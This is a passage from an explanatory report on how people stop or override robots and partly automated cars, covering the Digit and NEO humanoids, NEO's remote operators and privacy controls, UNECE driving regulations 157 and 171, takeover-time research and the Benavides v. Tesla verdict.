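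ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning, falling or leaning too far because of a failure or foreseeable misuse. Its stability tests were written for wheelchairs, and Prather and Keller note that it doesn't address robots that balance themselves or change their footing as they walk. ISO has been revising the 2014 edition to cover service robots more broadly.

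A manufacturer can therefore follow the household standard without any agreed test of whether its robot gets down safely when someone presses stop. The industrial draft also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. Pans of hot oil are similarly dangerous and are common in kitchens.

Factories can make up for missing standards with fences and training. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, and that proving a robot safe in a shop or a home will take far more evidence. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit notes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) that homes contain children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects. Companies including the home robot maker 1X are already taking large orders for robots meant to work beside people. Until suitable standards exist,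 buyers have to trust the maker's own tests.

One way to avoid the problem is to build the robot on wheels instead of legs, though it then can't climb stairs. Legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A robot on a broad, heavy wheeled base can stay upright when it loses power, so a conventional emergency stop works much better on it, although the robot may still drop what it is holding.

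### The button, the voice command and the restart

An emergency stop should be easy to see and hard to press by accident. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, specifies a red control on a yellow background where practicable. Digit has a button on its body and another on a wireless pendant. Anyone close enough to press the body button is standing where the robot could fall. The pendant works from a distance but can be misplaced. If a lost signal triggers a stop, a flat pendant battery will make the robot kneel unnecessarily, and an owner tired of such interruptions may look for a way to disable them. Fixed wall buttons avoid these problems, but the family would need one in every room the robot uses.

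A voice command does not meet the traditional definition of an emergency stop. ISO (2006), an edition of the emergency-stop standard that has since been replaced, defined the device as a manually actuated control and required a single human action to start the stop. Shouting is a single action, but it works only if the robot's microphones and software can pick up and recognise the word over noise such as a running tap. An app is worse in a hurry because the owner must find the phone, unlock it and open the app, and the command may then pass through a router and the manufacturer's servers.

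Both are still worth having as extra ways to stop the robot. Someone who has fallen, or whose hands are full, may have no other way to stop it, and an owner at work can use an app when a camera shows something going wrong. They should not be the only controls, and the manufacturer should not call them emergency stops.

Anyone in the home should be able to press the button, including visitors and children old enough to understand it. A password or fingerprint check would delay the stop and prevent a bystander in danger from using it. Children will sometimes press it for fun, and a visitor may press it at a bad moment. A false alarm does little harm if the robot kneels with empty hands, but far more if it is carrying hot oil.

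Restarting calls for more caution than stopping. A diagram in the first edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), shows that after someone starts the stop, someone must reset it before the machine can be restarted. For a home robot, the reset should require an authorised adult in the same room, who can check that nobody is underneath or within reach. Standing up is itself risky because the robot has to regain its balance with people nearby. The robot should also not resume the interrupted task until someone confirms it, because a pan may have moved or a child may have sat down in its path since the stop.

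The robot also needs to show why it is on the floor. A Digit 5 that has knelt to let someone pass may get up by itself, while one that a person has stopped must stay down until somebody resets it. Both look the same from across a room, so a different coloured light for each would let people see whether it is safe to walk past.

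## NEO: a home robot that a remote worker may drive

NEO is a humanoid robot that the Californian company 1X builds for private homes. It is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. Its motors pull on cords that work like tendons, and a soft polymer lattice covers its body under a washable knitted suit. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, it walks at 1.4 metres a second and its battery lasts four hours per charge. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, adds that renters must commit to six months.

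When 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a "1X Expert", a company worker who guides the robot remotely.

1X says this worker can "remotely supervise" the robot, but in demonstrations workers have teleoperated it. They wear virtual reality headsets and move the robot with two hand controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Supervision would be closer to remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends advice or permission while the machine controls its own movements.

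Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This should keep it away from pans of hot oil for now, if the robot or its operator can tell that a pan is hot, which is difficult through an ordinary camera.

### Deliveries, and how much people still do

1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days. *NEO Factory* (2026), 1X's April update for buyers, explains that the first robots off the production line are going to company staff, who test them at home, and that some customers will have to wait beyond 2026. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated Børnich's promise that it would reach homes within the year. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian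 magazine article from October, announces in its headline that humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, but it describes orders and demonstrations, not a delivery. So it appears that no paying customer had a NEO by early November, and that nobody outside the company had lived with its controls.

In the best-known independent test, which Stern ran in October 2025, an operator controlled every movement as NEO fetched water from a fridge, put forks in a dishwasher and folded a sweater. Компьютерра reports that when the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* tried NEO, it couldn't pick an object up off the floor and had trouble keeping its balance, so a person finished the tasks. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own.

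Børnich told Stern that NEO would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped, though the quality would vary. A day later he wrote that 1X hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work. The hardware has since improved. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but says NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

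1X promises "basic autonomy" on its product page but doesn't estimate how much of the work people will do. For comparison, the rival robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts in thirty homes that were new to it. The same system without pretraining on video of people succeeded in 9%. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. If NEO did equally well, it would fail in 44% of attempts, and the owner or a remote worker would have to finish the job.

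### The owner's controls

Engadget's *1X Neo is a $20,000 home robot that will learn chores* lists most of the controls 1X has promised. The company has described each only briefly, so the third column of this table is an inference from how such systems usually work.

| Control | Promised or shown | What probably enforces it | Effect for a guest, child or carer without the app |
|---|---|---|---|
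| Approving a remote session | Promised | Software | None, because the owner consents for everyone |
| Scheduling sessions | Promised | Software | None, unless the owner tells them the times |
| Ending a task early | Not on 1X's feature list | Unknown | They can ask the operator to stop |
| No-go zones | Promised | A software map | Protects their room only if the owner marks it |
| Blurring people | Promised | Software that detects people | May hide them, but they can't check |
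| Lights on the head | The lights exist, but their use in remote sessions is a promise | Software that switches the lights | Useful to anyone who can see them and knows what they mean |

Engadget reports that a worker can't take control without the owner's approval. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the owner sets time windows during which operators may connect. These arrangements could differ, since an owner who sets a window may not be asked to approve each session. Suppose the owner opens a window every Tuesday from ten until noon, and a carer arrives at eleven to help the owner's father wash. If the approval covers the whole window, a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras when the carer walks in. Asking the owner again at the start of each session would help, and so would a spoken warning that gives anyone in the room time to object.

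An owner can start a chore with a button or a spoken command. The product page also lists monitoring the robot and piloting it from the app, but no way to cut off a worker halfway through a task. During a remote session, the worker can hear through the robot's microphones and will probably understand even a garbled or frightened shout of "stop." But the worker decides whether to obey, and both the shout and the worker's response have to cross the internet. Owners need a control that disconnects the worker immediately and lets the robot stop without falling over. 1X's list of safety features includes the soft body and covered joints, but no emergency stop button.

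Published accounts of the no-go zones differ. The Robot Report, a trade news site, describes them as places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. Under the second version, NEO could still walk into a bedroom by itself with its cameras on. Even the stricter version limits only where the robot stands, so from the hallway its two wide-angle cameras can still see far into a bedroom through an open door.

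1X has left open whether the robot or the company's servers blur people in the video. If the robot does it before the video leaves the house, the company never receives a clear picture of them. If the servers do it, the company may hold the original even though the operator sees only a blurred figure. Blurring could also make the work less safe, since an operator using the robot to carry a box past a toddler needs to see exactly where the child's feet are.

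Of these controls, only the lights are designed for everyone in the room. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* reports that 1X says rings on NEO's ears light up when remote control is active. According to the product page, the rings show the robot's "state and status" more generally, such as its battery and attention. A guest who sees a lit ring may not know whether a stranger is watching or the battery is low. Some laptop makers wire the camera's light to its power supply, so the camera can't run with the light off. If ordinary software controls NEO's rings, a fault or an intruder could leave them dark while someone is watching.

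Stern's test included a much clearer signal, a voice that announced, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." A five-year-old or a blind visitor could understand that without an app or a manual. 1X could include such an announcement in every session and repeat it whenever someone new enters the room.

### What the owner can find out afterwards

Suppose the owner comes home to a broken glass. The neural network may have made the robot grip the glass too hard, or a worker may have misjudged the grip, since a VR headset gives no sense of touch. A slow connection could also have delayed the worker's command to let go. The first fault calls for retraining the network, the second for better controls or a more careful worker, and the third perhaps for a new router, but the owner can't tell from the broken glass which one occurred.

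To tell them apart, the owner would need a record of who was in control at each moment, the last instruction, and the last few seconds of video. 1X's feature list doesn't include such a record. An advantage of teleoperation is that the owner could ask the worker what happened. But the worker is employed by the company that might have to pay for the damage, so the owner would still want the record.

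It is also unclear what an owner can learn about the recordings. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which people must accept when they pre-order, covers visits to the website and other dealings with the company. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras or guests in the home. Depending on where they live, customers may have a right to get a copy of their personal information or have 1X delete it. The company could publish a fuller policy before deliveries begin, but people have been paying deposits without one.

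Børnich has said that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 must accept that an operator will see inside the home. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X has also said that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, and that the company doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it. The opt-out is consistent with Børnich's statement if it stops 1X from training its software on the video but doesn't stop the operator from watching it. An owner could easily think that opting out means nobody is watching.

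### Labels on robot videos

Most people will see a home robot in a video before they meet one. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026 for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had one, and a video from the Chinese company AGIBOT had a partial label. Five had no such statement: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner left the tenth, from 1X, unchecked because it had no captions to read. None of the videos identified a moment when a person was steering.

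This is a small sample of publicity material, and we have only the makers' word that the labels are accurate. Labeling also varies within a company. Unitree had marked another of its recent videos as fully autonomous but put no label on its new robot's launch video. That might mean someone was steering the robot, or that nobody thought to add a label.

The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X's launch video marked two scenes as autonomous, one in which NEO answers the door and one in which it puts away dishes. Børnich then explained that the on-screen text from the robot's planning software marked the autonomous scenes. A viewer who hadn't read his reply would have had to infer that a person might be controlling the robot in the other scenes. 1X's post of the video on X had about 69 million impressions, and its text included no label.

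If a label appears only when the robot acts alone, people have to guess who is controlling it when the label is absent. In a home, it would be safer to label the remote sessions, because a guest who doesn't know that a stranger is watching may undress in front of the robot. Failing to notice that the robot is autonomous does a guest little harm.

### The case for remote workers, and the case against

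Homes vary far more than factories, and 1X argues that NEO can only learn to work in them by practising there. Each remote session completes a chore and records an example for training the neural network. Børnich presents data sharing as the customer's choice, and says people who share more get a more useful robot. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told Stern.

Crowe (2025) goes further in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*. He doubts that humanoids will soon do laundry or load dishwashers on their own, and wants 1X to sell teleoperation as the main service, with cleaners and carers working through robots from miles away, so that customers get a useful robot now. On the loss of privacy, he cites Kyle Vogt, whose company is also building a home robot. Vogt points out that people sometimes accept such trade-offs more readily than expected,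 as they did with Uber and Airbnb. Crowe adds that 1X would need to be open about when a person is in control. A trained worker could also stop the robot from making an obvious mistake while the owner is out.

Critics object mainly to what the cameras capture. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former head of the New York Attorney General's internet bureau, told TechRadar that the data includes live video of the home and images of everyone in it, including children. A court could order the company to hand it over, or an intruder could steal it. She added that once a company has trained a model on such data, the training is virtually impossible to undo. An owner who withdraws permission can therefore end future sessions but can't remove what the network has already learned.

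In a TechRadar poll of its WhatsApp followers, 340 of 870 respondents (39%) called a robot learning from data in their homes awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy with the training. Readers of a technology site who choose to answer a poll don't represent the public, but they are likely early customers. Ynetnews raises a separate concern about the pay and conditions of operators whose work trains the machines that may replace them.

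Remote work also makes the owner depend on 1X. If the company raised its prices, closed the service or went bankrupt, a $20,000 robot might still open doors but no longer fold laundry. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that the published specifications are not a warranty, and leave the terms of sale to be shown at purchase. The terms of sale will matter a great deal if the company can also switch the robot off.

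### Who holds the last switch

In 2025, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan reported that his iLife A11 robot vacuum had been constantly sending data to its manufacturer. He blocked the uploads but left software updates alone. The vacuum worked for a few days and then would not start. A repair centre found nothing wrong, but the vacuum failed again after it came home. Narayanan eventually took it apart and found in its logs that a command sent from outside had disabled it. When he reversed the command, the vacuum worked.

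This is one owner's account, and an automatic system may have sent the command without any employee deciding to punish him. He still lost the use of a machine he had paid for, and he got no explanation until he found one in the logs himself, which few owners could do. The 1X pre-order terms don't mention remote disabling, so they neither allow nor prohibit it.

An owner who stops a robot is responding to what is happening in the room, and a mistaken stop affects only that robot. The maker usually can't see the room but can see patterns across thousands of homes. If a software update made NEO's hands clamp shut without warning, 1X might learn of it from the first ten accidents and prevent a hundred more. But a mistaken command from 1X would reach every robot at once, and the company plans to build up to 10,000 a year at first. Some robots would be on the stairs or holding something when the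 command arrived, so a maker should normally let them come to a safe stop and then prevent a restart.

A maker therefore has a good reason to keep some power to disable a dangerous robot, and perhaps a stolen one. An owner's refusal to share data doesn't give the maker the same reason, because a robot that keeps its video at home is no more dangerous to the people around it. The maker could fairly withdraw the remote service, which needs the video, while leaving the robot able to do whatever it can do alone. Whenever the maker disables a robot, it should tell the owner why and how to appeal.

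### A frightened visitor and a server that is offline

Suppose 1X's servers are offline and NEO is carrying a laundry basket along a hallway when a visitor who has never seen the robot backs against the wall and shouts "stop". The owner calls from the kitchen, "Carry on, it's fine."

The robot should stop first. If hitting the visitor is 1,000 times as bad as a minute's delay, stopping is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 0.1% chance that the visitor has noticed a real danger. The visitor is also closer and may have seen something the owner can't see from the kitchen.

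The owner's instruction still counts, but it shouldn't restart the robot straight away. The owner can go into the hall, see what frightened the visitor and either reassure them or send the robot round another way. If the visitor is still afraid, NEO can do the laundry in another room. The owner has the right to decide whether the robot works in the house, but not to make a guest stand within its reach. The visitor's stop should lapse once they are safely away from the robot, because an owner with a disability may depend on it, and a nervous guest shouldn't be able to leave them without help all afternoon.

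If the server is offline, what still works depends on where the software runs. 1X says that NEO's on-board computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on remote servers, but it has not shown that these functions include understanding a shouted "stop". If the command must go through a server, NEO will not respond to the visitor's shout during an outage, and the owner's app may not work either. A button on the robot would avoid this problem, but the visitor would have to get close enough to press it.

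If the connection fails while a remote worker is driving NEO, the robot may be in the middle of a step and has to stop by itself, as Digit does when it loses contact with its controller. When the connection returns, the worker should ask for permission again before moving the robot, because the owner approved the session before the visitor arrived.

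## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Many cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches while a person sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. That person can intervene more easily than an owner trying to stop NEO from another room, because the steering wheel and pedals are within reach and need no internet connection. But at 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so a driver who has stopped paying attention may take control too late.

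The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that many countries apply, in Europe and beyond. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance, in which the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver supervises throughout and remains responsible. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers conditional automation, in which the system drives and the driver may look away, but must resume driving when the car signals a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

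The 2023 version of Regulation 157 allows conditional automation at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version had a limit of 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS* by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Cars that need no driver come under UN Regulation 185, which UNECE's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

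### Taking control with the wheel and pedals

The same movement of a hand or foot can have different effects under the two regulations.

| Driver's action | Assistance (Regulation 171) | Conditional automation (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel | Overrides the steering, and must not take more than 50 newtons of effort | Overrides the steering once the force and duration pass a threshold |
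| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which stays off until the driver takes a separate action | Overrides speed control and starts a takeover request |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards | May override speed control, and starts a takeover request |
| Pressing the off switch | Works at any time | Needs a deliberate input, such as a double press, from a driver who has control of the steering |

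Regulation 171 caps the force needed to override assisted steering at 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a 5 kg weight, so that the driver can overpower the motor that turns the wheel. Regulation 157 instead requires a minimum force, because a driver who is reading may knock the wheel with a knee. The manufacturer chooses the force and how long it must last, and has to justify both to the testers. The threshold must also depend on whether the driver is attentive, which the car judges from gaze or head movement. The same pull on the wheel will presumably take effect sooner from a driver watching the road than from one looking at a phone.

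Braking switches conditional automation off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver brakes with both hands off the wheel, the car slows down and asks the driver to take over, but it keeps steering because otherwise nobody would be. Once a takeover request has begun, an attentive driver can switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel.

### When the car may resist the driver

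According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. If the system detects that a driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The manufacturer may use a different override strategy for severe failures, and testers have to assess it.

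A driver startled by a takeover request might swing the wheel left while a lorry is alongside. Weakening that steering input could save several lives. This is the strongest practical case for letting a car sometimes override its driver, because the system has been tracking the lorry and the driver hasn't been watching it. The exception covers only an imminent collision, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid.

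The exception still depends on the car's sensors being right. If the car mistakes a shadow for a lorry and fails to detect a mattress in the lane ahead, it may resist the swerve that would have avoided the mattress. The driver then has the same problem as the owner of the kitchen robot that classified the stock as dirty water with high confidence. Regulation 157 permits but doesn't require this resistance, so two cars approved under it may respond differently to the same turn of the wheel.

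The override rules for driver assistance in Regulation 171 have no matching exception. A later version mentions systems that hold back the accelerator to keep the car within its limits when the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must be able to override that too.

### What happens during a takeover request

A takeover request under Regulation 157 starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops immediately. The display must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a vibration, such as a shaking seat or a tug of the brakes. The car keeps driving in the meantime.

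If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting the fallback manoeuvre. It then switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. If the car can't do so safely, it stops in its own lane. The table gives the distances for a car that stays at 130 km/h until the fallback manoeuvre begins, with an average takeover time from laboratory studies for comparison.

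| Event | Seconds after the request | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured takeover | 2.7 | 98 |
| Latest escalation of the request | 4 | 144 |
| Earliest start of the fallback manoeuvre | 10 | 361 |
| Car stationary after braking at 4 m/s² | 19 | 524 |

The driver doesn't always get ten seconds to take over. When a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. But if a load falls off a truck, the car can request a takeover only once it has detected the load, and after a severe failure it may start the fallback manoeuvre immediately. The car must therefore be able to brake for an obstacle without the driver. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s² would stop it from 130 km/h in about 81 metres, which is less than the distance it travels while an average driver is taking over.

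The car also has to check that somebody is there to respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. To count the driver as available, it must detect two separate signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and 15 seconds later it must issue a takeover request. A driver who faints could go 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and 10 more before the fallback manoeuvre. The car would travel almost two kilometres in that time. The system is still driving throughout, so this is much less dangerous than it would be with driver assistance.

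Investigators can later use the car's records to find out who did what. The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires the car to record whether the driver switched the system off with the button or by steering, braking or accelerating. The car must also record the reason for each takeover request: a planned event, an unplanned one, an unavailable or absent driver, or a system failure. It won't start automated driving unless the recorder is working. The owner of NEO would need a similar record after finding a broken glass. Such a record shows who was in control but doesn't explain a mistake in the system's judgement, such as taking a shadow for a lorry.

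### How quickly and how well people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. The averages for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road.

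Much of that variation reflects how urgently people had to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest driver took nearly 26. A car at 130 km/h travels 220 metres in 6.1 seconds. The slowest drivers might well have been quicker in an emergency, but a rule based on the average would not have allowed for the time they took here.

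Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With less warning, drivers reacted sooner but drove worse, for example checking their mirrors less. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off, which at 130 km/h is about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres. So the ten seconds in Regulation 157 is enough for most people to take the wheel, but may not be enough for them to drive well.

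Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that something is about to happen. Since practice makes people faster, the results probably overstate how quickly a driver would respond to a first takeover request after months of uneventful motorway trips. But simulators can't reproduce the fear of a real crash, which might make some people react faster.

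### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

During a takeover request, the car alerts the driver to take control. A driver using assistance often gets no such alert, because the system may not detect its own mistake. The driver then has to notice the mistake while watching a system that is nearly always right.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that automation also leaves people with the situations its designers couldn't handle, while taking away the routine practice that would have prepared them.

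The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges the risk that drivers will supervise less as the system gets better. Its answer is driver monitoring, in which the car checks for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Above 10 km/h, the original version requires these warnings:

- Eyes off the road. The car must warn the driver within 5 seconds and give a stronger warning within another 3. Within 5 more seconds, it must tell the driver to take direct control.
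- Hands off the wheel. The car must warn the driver after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The stronger warning follows within another 10 seconds.
- No response. Within 10 seconds of the first stronger warning, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop.

A driver who looks down at a phone and never looks up could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop. If the system had failed to detect a stationary car 200 metres ahead, the only warning before impact would come at 5 seconds, when the two cars were about 20 metres apart.

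Drivers can also easily fake attention by glancing at the road. The original rules can count a driver as attentive again after as little as a fifth of a second of looking at the road, although manufacturers must have some way of dealing with repeated short glances away. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, studied 14 people driving a Tesla for a month in 2024, the drivers learned when to expect the attention warnings and responded before the warnings escalated. The warnings were more reliable at changing what drivers did with their hands than at keeping their attention on the road.

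Cameras cannot yet detect when a driver's mind is wandering. UNECE states this in the regulation's introduction, and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, makes it the main objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Frank Mütze, the council's automation specialist, argues that nobody can watch a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second when it fails.

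Better assistance can still make driving safer, because the risk is the system's rate of dangerous mistakes multiplied by the chance that the driver misses one. Suppose a poor system makes such a mistake every 100 km and an alert driver misses one in twenty. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 2,000 km. If a better system makes a mistake every 500 km but its bored driver misses half of them, one goes uncorrected every 1,000 km, which is twice as often. With an excellent system that makes a mistake every 10,000 km, the same bored driver would miss one only every 20,000 km. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that the driver stops paying attention but not good enough to drive unsupervised. Only crash data can show whether a particular system is in this range.

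### The 2026 amendments to Regulation 171

UNECE has meanwhile allowed assistance systems to do more. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a first set of amendments as adopted. These let cars skip the hands-on warnings and start some manoeuvres themselves. On motorways, drivers could take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but at that speed the eyes-on warning had to come after 3.5 seconds instead of 5. The car would therefore travel about 54 metres less before the warning.

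The same amendments address some of the tricks drivers use. A driver who looks back at the road after a warning and then away again for a second gets another warning immediately. A fixed stare also triggers a warning, since people who are really watching the road move their eyes. Drivers who ignore the warnings until the car has to stop itself cannot use the system for at least 30 minutes.

A second set of amendments followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel or on any road, including city streets, with hands on. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) adds that the amendments strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report safety-critical incidents to the authorities.

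These manoeuvres change how a driver overrides the car. If the driver has to confirm a lane change, the car stays in its lane until they do, but if the car starts the lane change itself, the driver has to act to prevent it. The original text already specified three seconds' notice of such manoeuvres where possible. In that time, a car at 130 km/h travels 108 metres, and the driver has to read the display, check the mirrors and decide whether to object. Experiments are needed to find out whether a spoken explanation would help.

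When officials discussed the second set in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway also worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

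Another proposal, due for a vote in November 2026, may move the boundary again by defining "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs describes these as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no crossings at road level. Norway asked what safety benefit the new category would bring, and China objected that it didn't fit the Chinese road classification system.

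### Mode confusion

Mode confusion happens when a person is mistaken about which state a machine is in. It can easily happen in a car that has both hands-off assistance and conditional automation, because the wheel turns by itself in both. The driver has to watch the road with hands-off assistance but may watch a film with conditional automation. Someone who mixes them up could watch a film while legally and practically in charge of the car.

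Under Regulation 171, an assistance system can be off or on, and when on it can be active or on standby. A system on standby may be ready to start, or it may be unable to, for instance because the road markings have disappeared. Some functions can be active while others are off. The driver can also override one function and leave another running. For example, pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control while the car keeps steering.

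Both regulations try to prevent confusion about how much of the driving the car is doing. Regulation 171 requires assistance to have a status display that nobody could mistake for that of an automated system. When a driver switches assistance off, or when conditional automation ends, the car may not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The manufacturer's advertising and manuals may not mislead customers about the level of automation. However, UNECE concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the material.

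### Benavides v. Tesla

An American lawsuit shows how a partial override can make it harder to assign blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot assistance system on. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

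McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control but left the steering assistance on. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because the driver was speeding, had overridden the system and wasn't looking at the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In court, McGee described expecting the car to warn of an obstacle and brake for it. If so, McGee had overridden part of the system without realising how much protection was lost.

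On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury found Tesla partly liable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a driver who overrides a system takes on all the responsibility. McGee's share was also too large to fit easily with the view that the manufacturer is responsible whenever its system is on. The verdict concerns one car and one set of advertisements and doesn't bind other courts, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason to anticipate that drivers will override part of a system while relying on the rest.

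Two simple changes might have helped without stopping McGee from taking control. The car could have sounded a warning as soon as McGee's foot overrode the speed control, and repeated it when McGee looked down. It could also have withheld steering assistance on a road that ended in a junction.

### Whether a design may count on the driver

There are good reasons to keep override available at all times. A driver may see a police officer waving traffic to one side, smell burning, or know that the lane ahead floods after heavy rain. The car's sensors can fail in ways its software doesn't detect. Alert drivers can take over in two or three seconds when the situation is urgent, so removing the steering wheel from today's conditionally automated cars would give up a real chance of preventing some crashes.

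A designer can't necessarily count on the driver for safety. One test of whether a design does so is what happens if the driver does nothing. A car with conditional automation has to avoid foreseeable collisions by itself and then stop. A car with driver assistance has emergency braking, which Regulation 171 requires, but it may still hit something its sensors have missed. Assistance therefore relies on the driver to notice the danger, and laboratory evidence suggests that the driver will often be slow, out of practice or thinking about something else.

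Supporters of driver assistance can fairly argue that drivers without it also look at their phones, and that a car that steers and brakes for a distracted driver may save more people than it harms. That could well be true of a given system, but manufacturers should have to show it with crash data from ordinary drivers, not with tests in which an alert engineer takes over on time.

After the fallback manoeuvre, the driver still has to move the car. It may have stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic coming up behind it at 130 km/h. Under Regulation 157, it must stay there with its hazard lights on until somebody drives it away manually, and it won't drive itself again until the next time the engine starts. A driver who was only slow to respond can get it off the road within seconds, but if the driver is unconscious, the car stays in the lane until help arrives.

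## Driverless taxis: who can stop the car and who can say what it did

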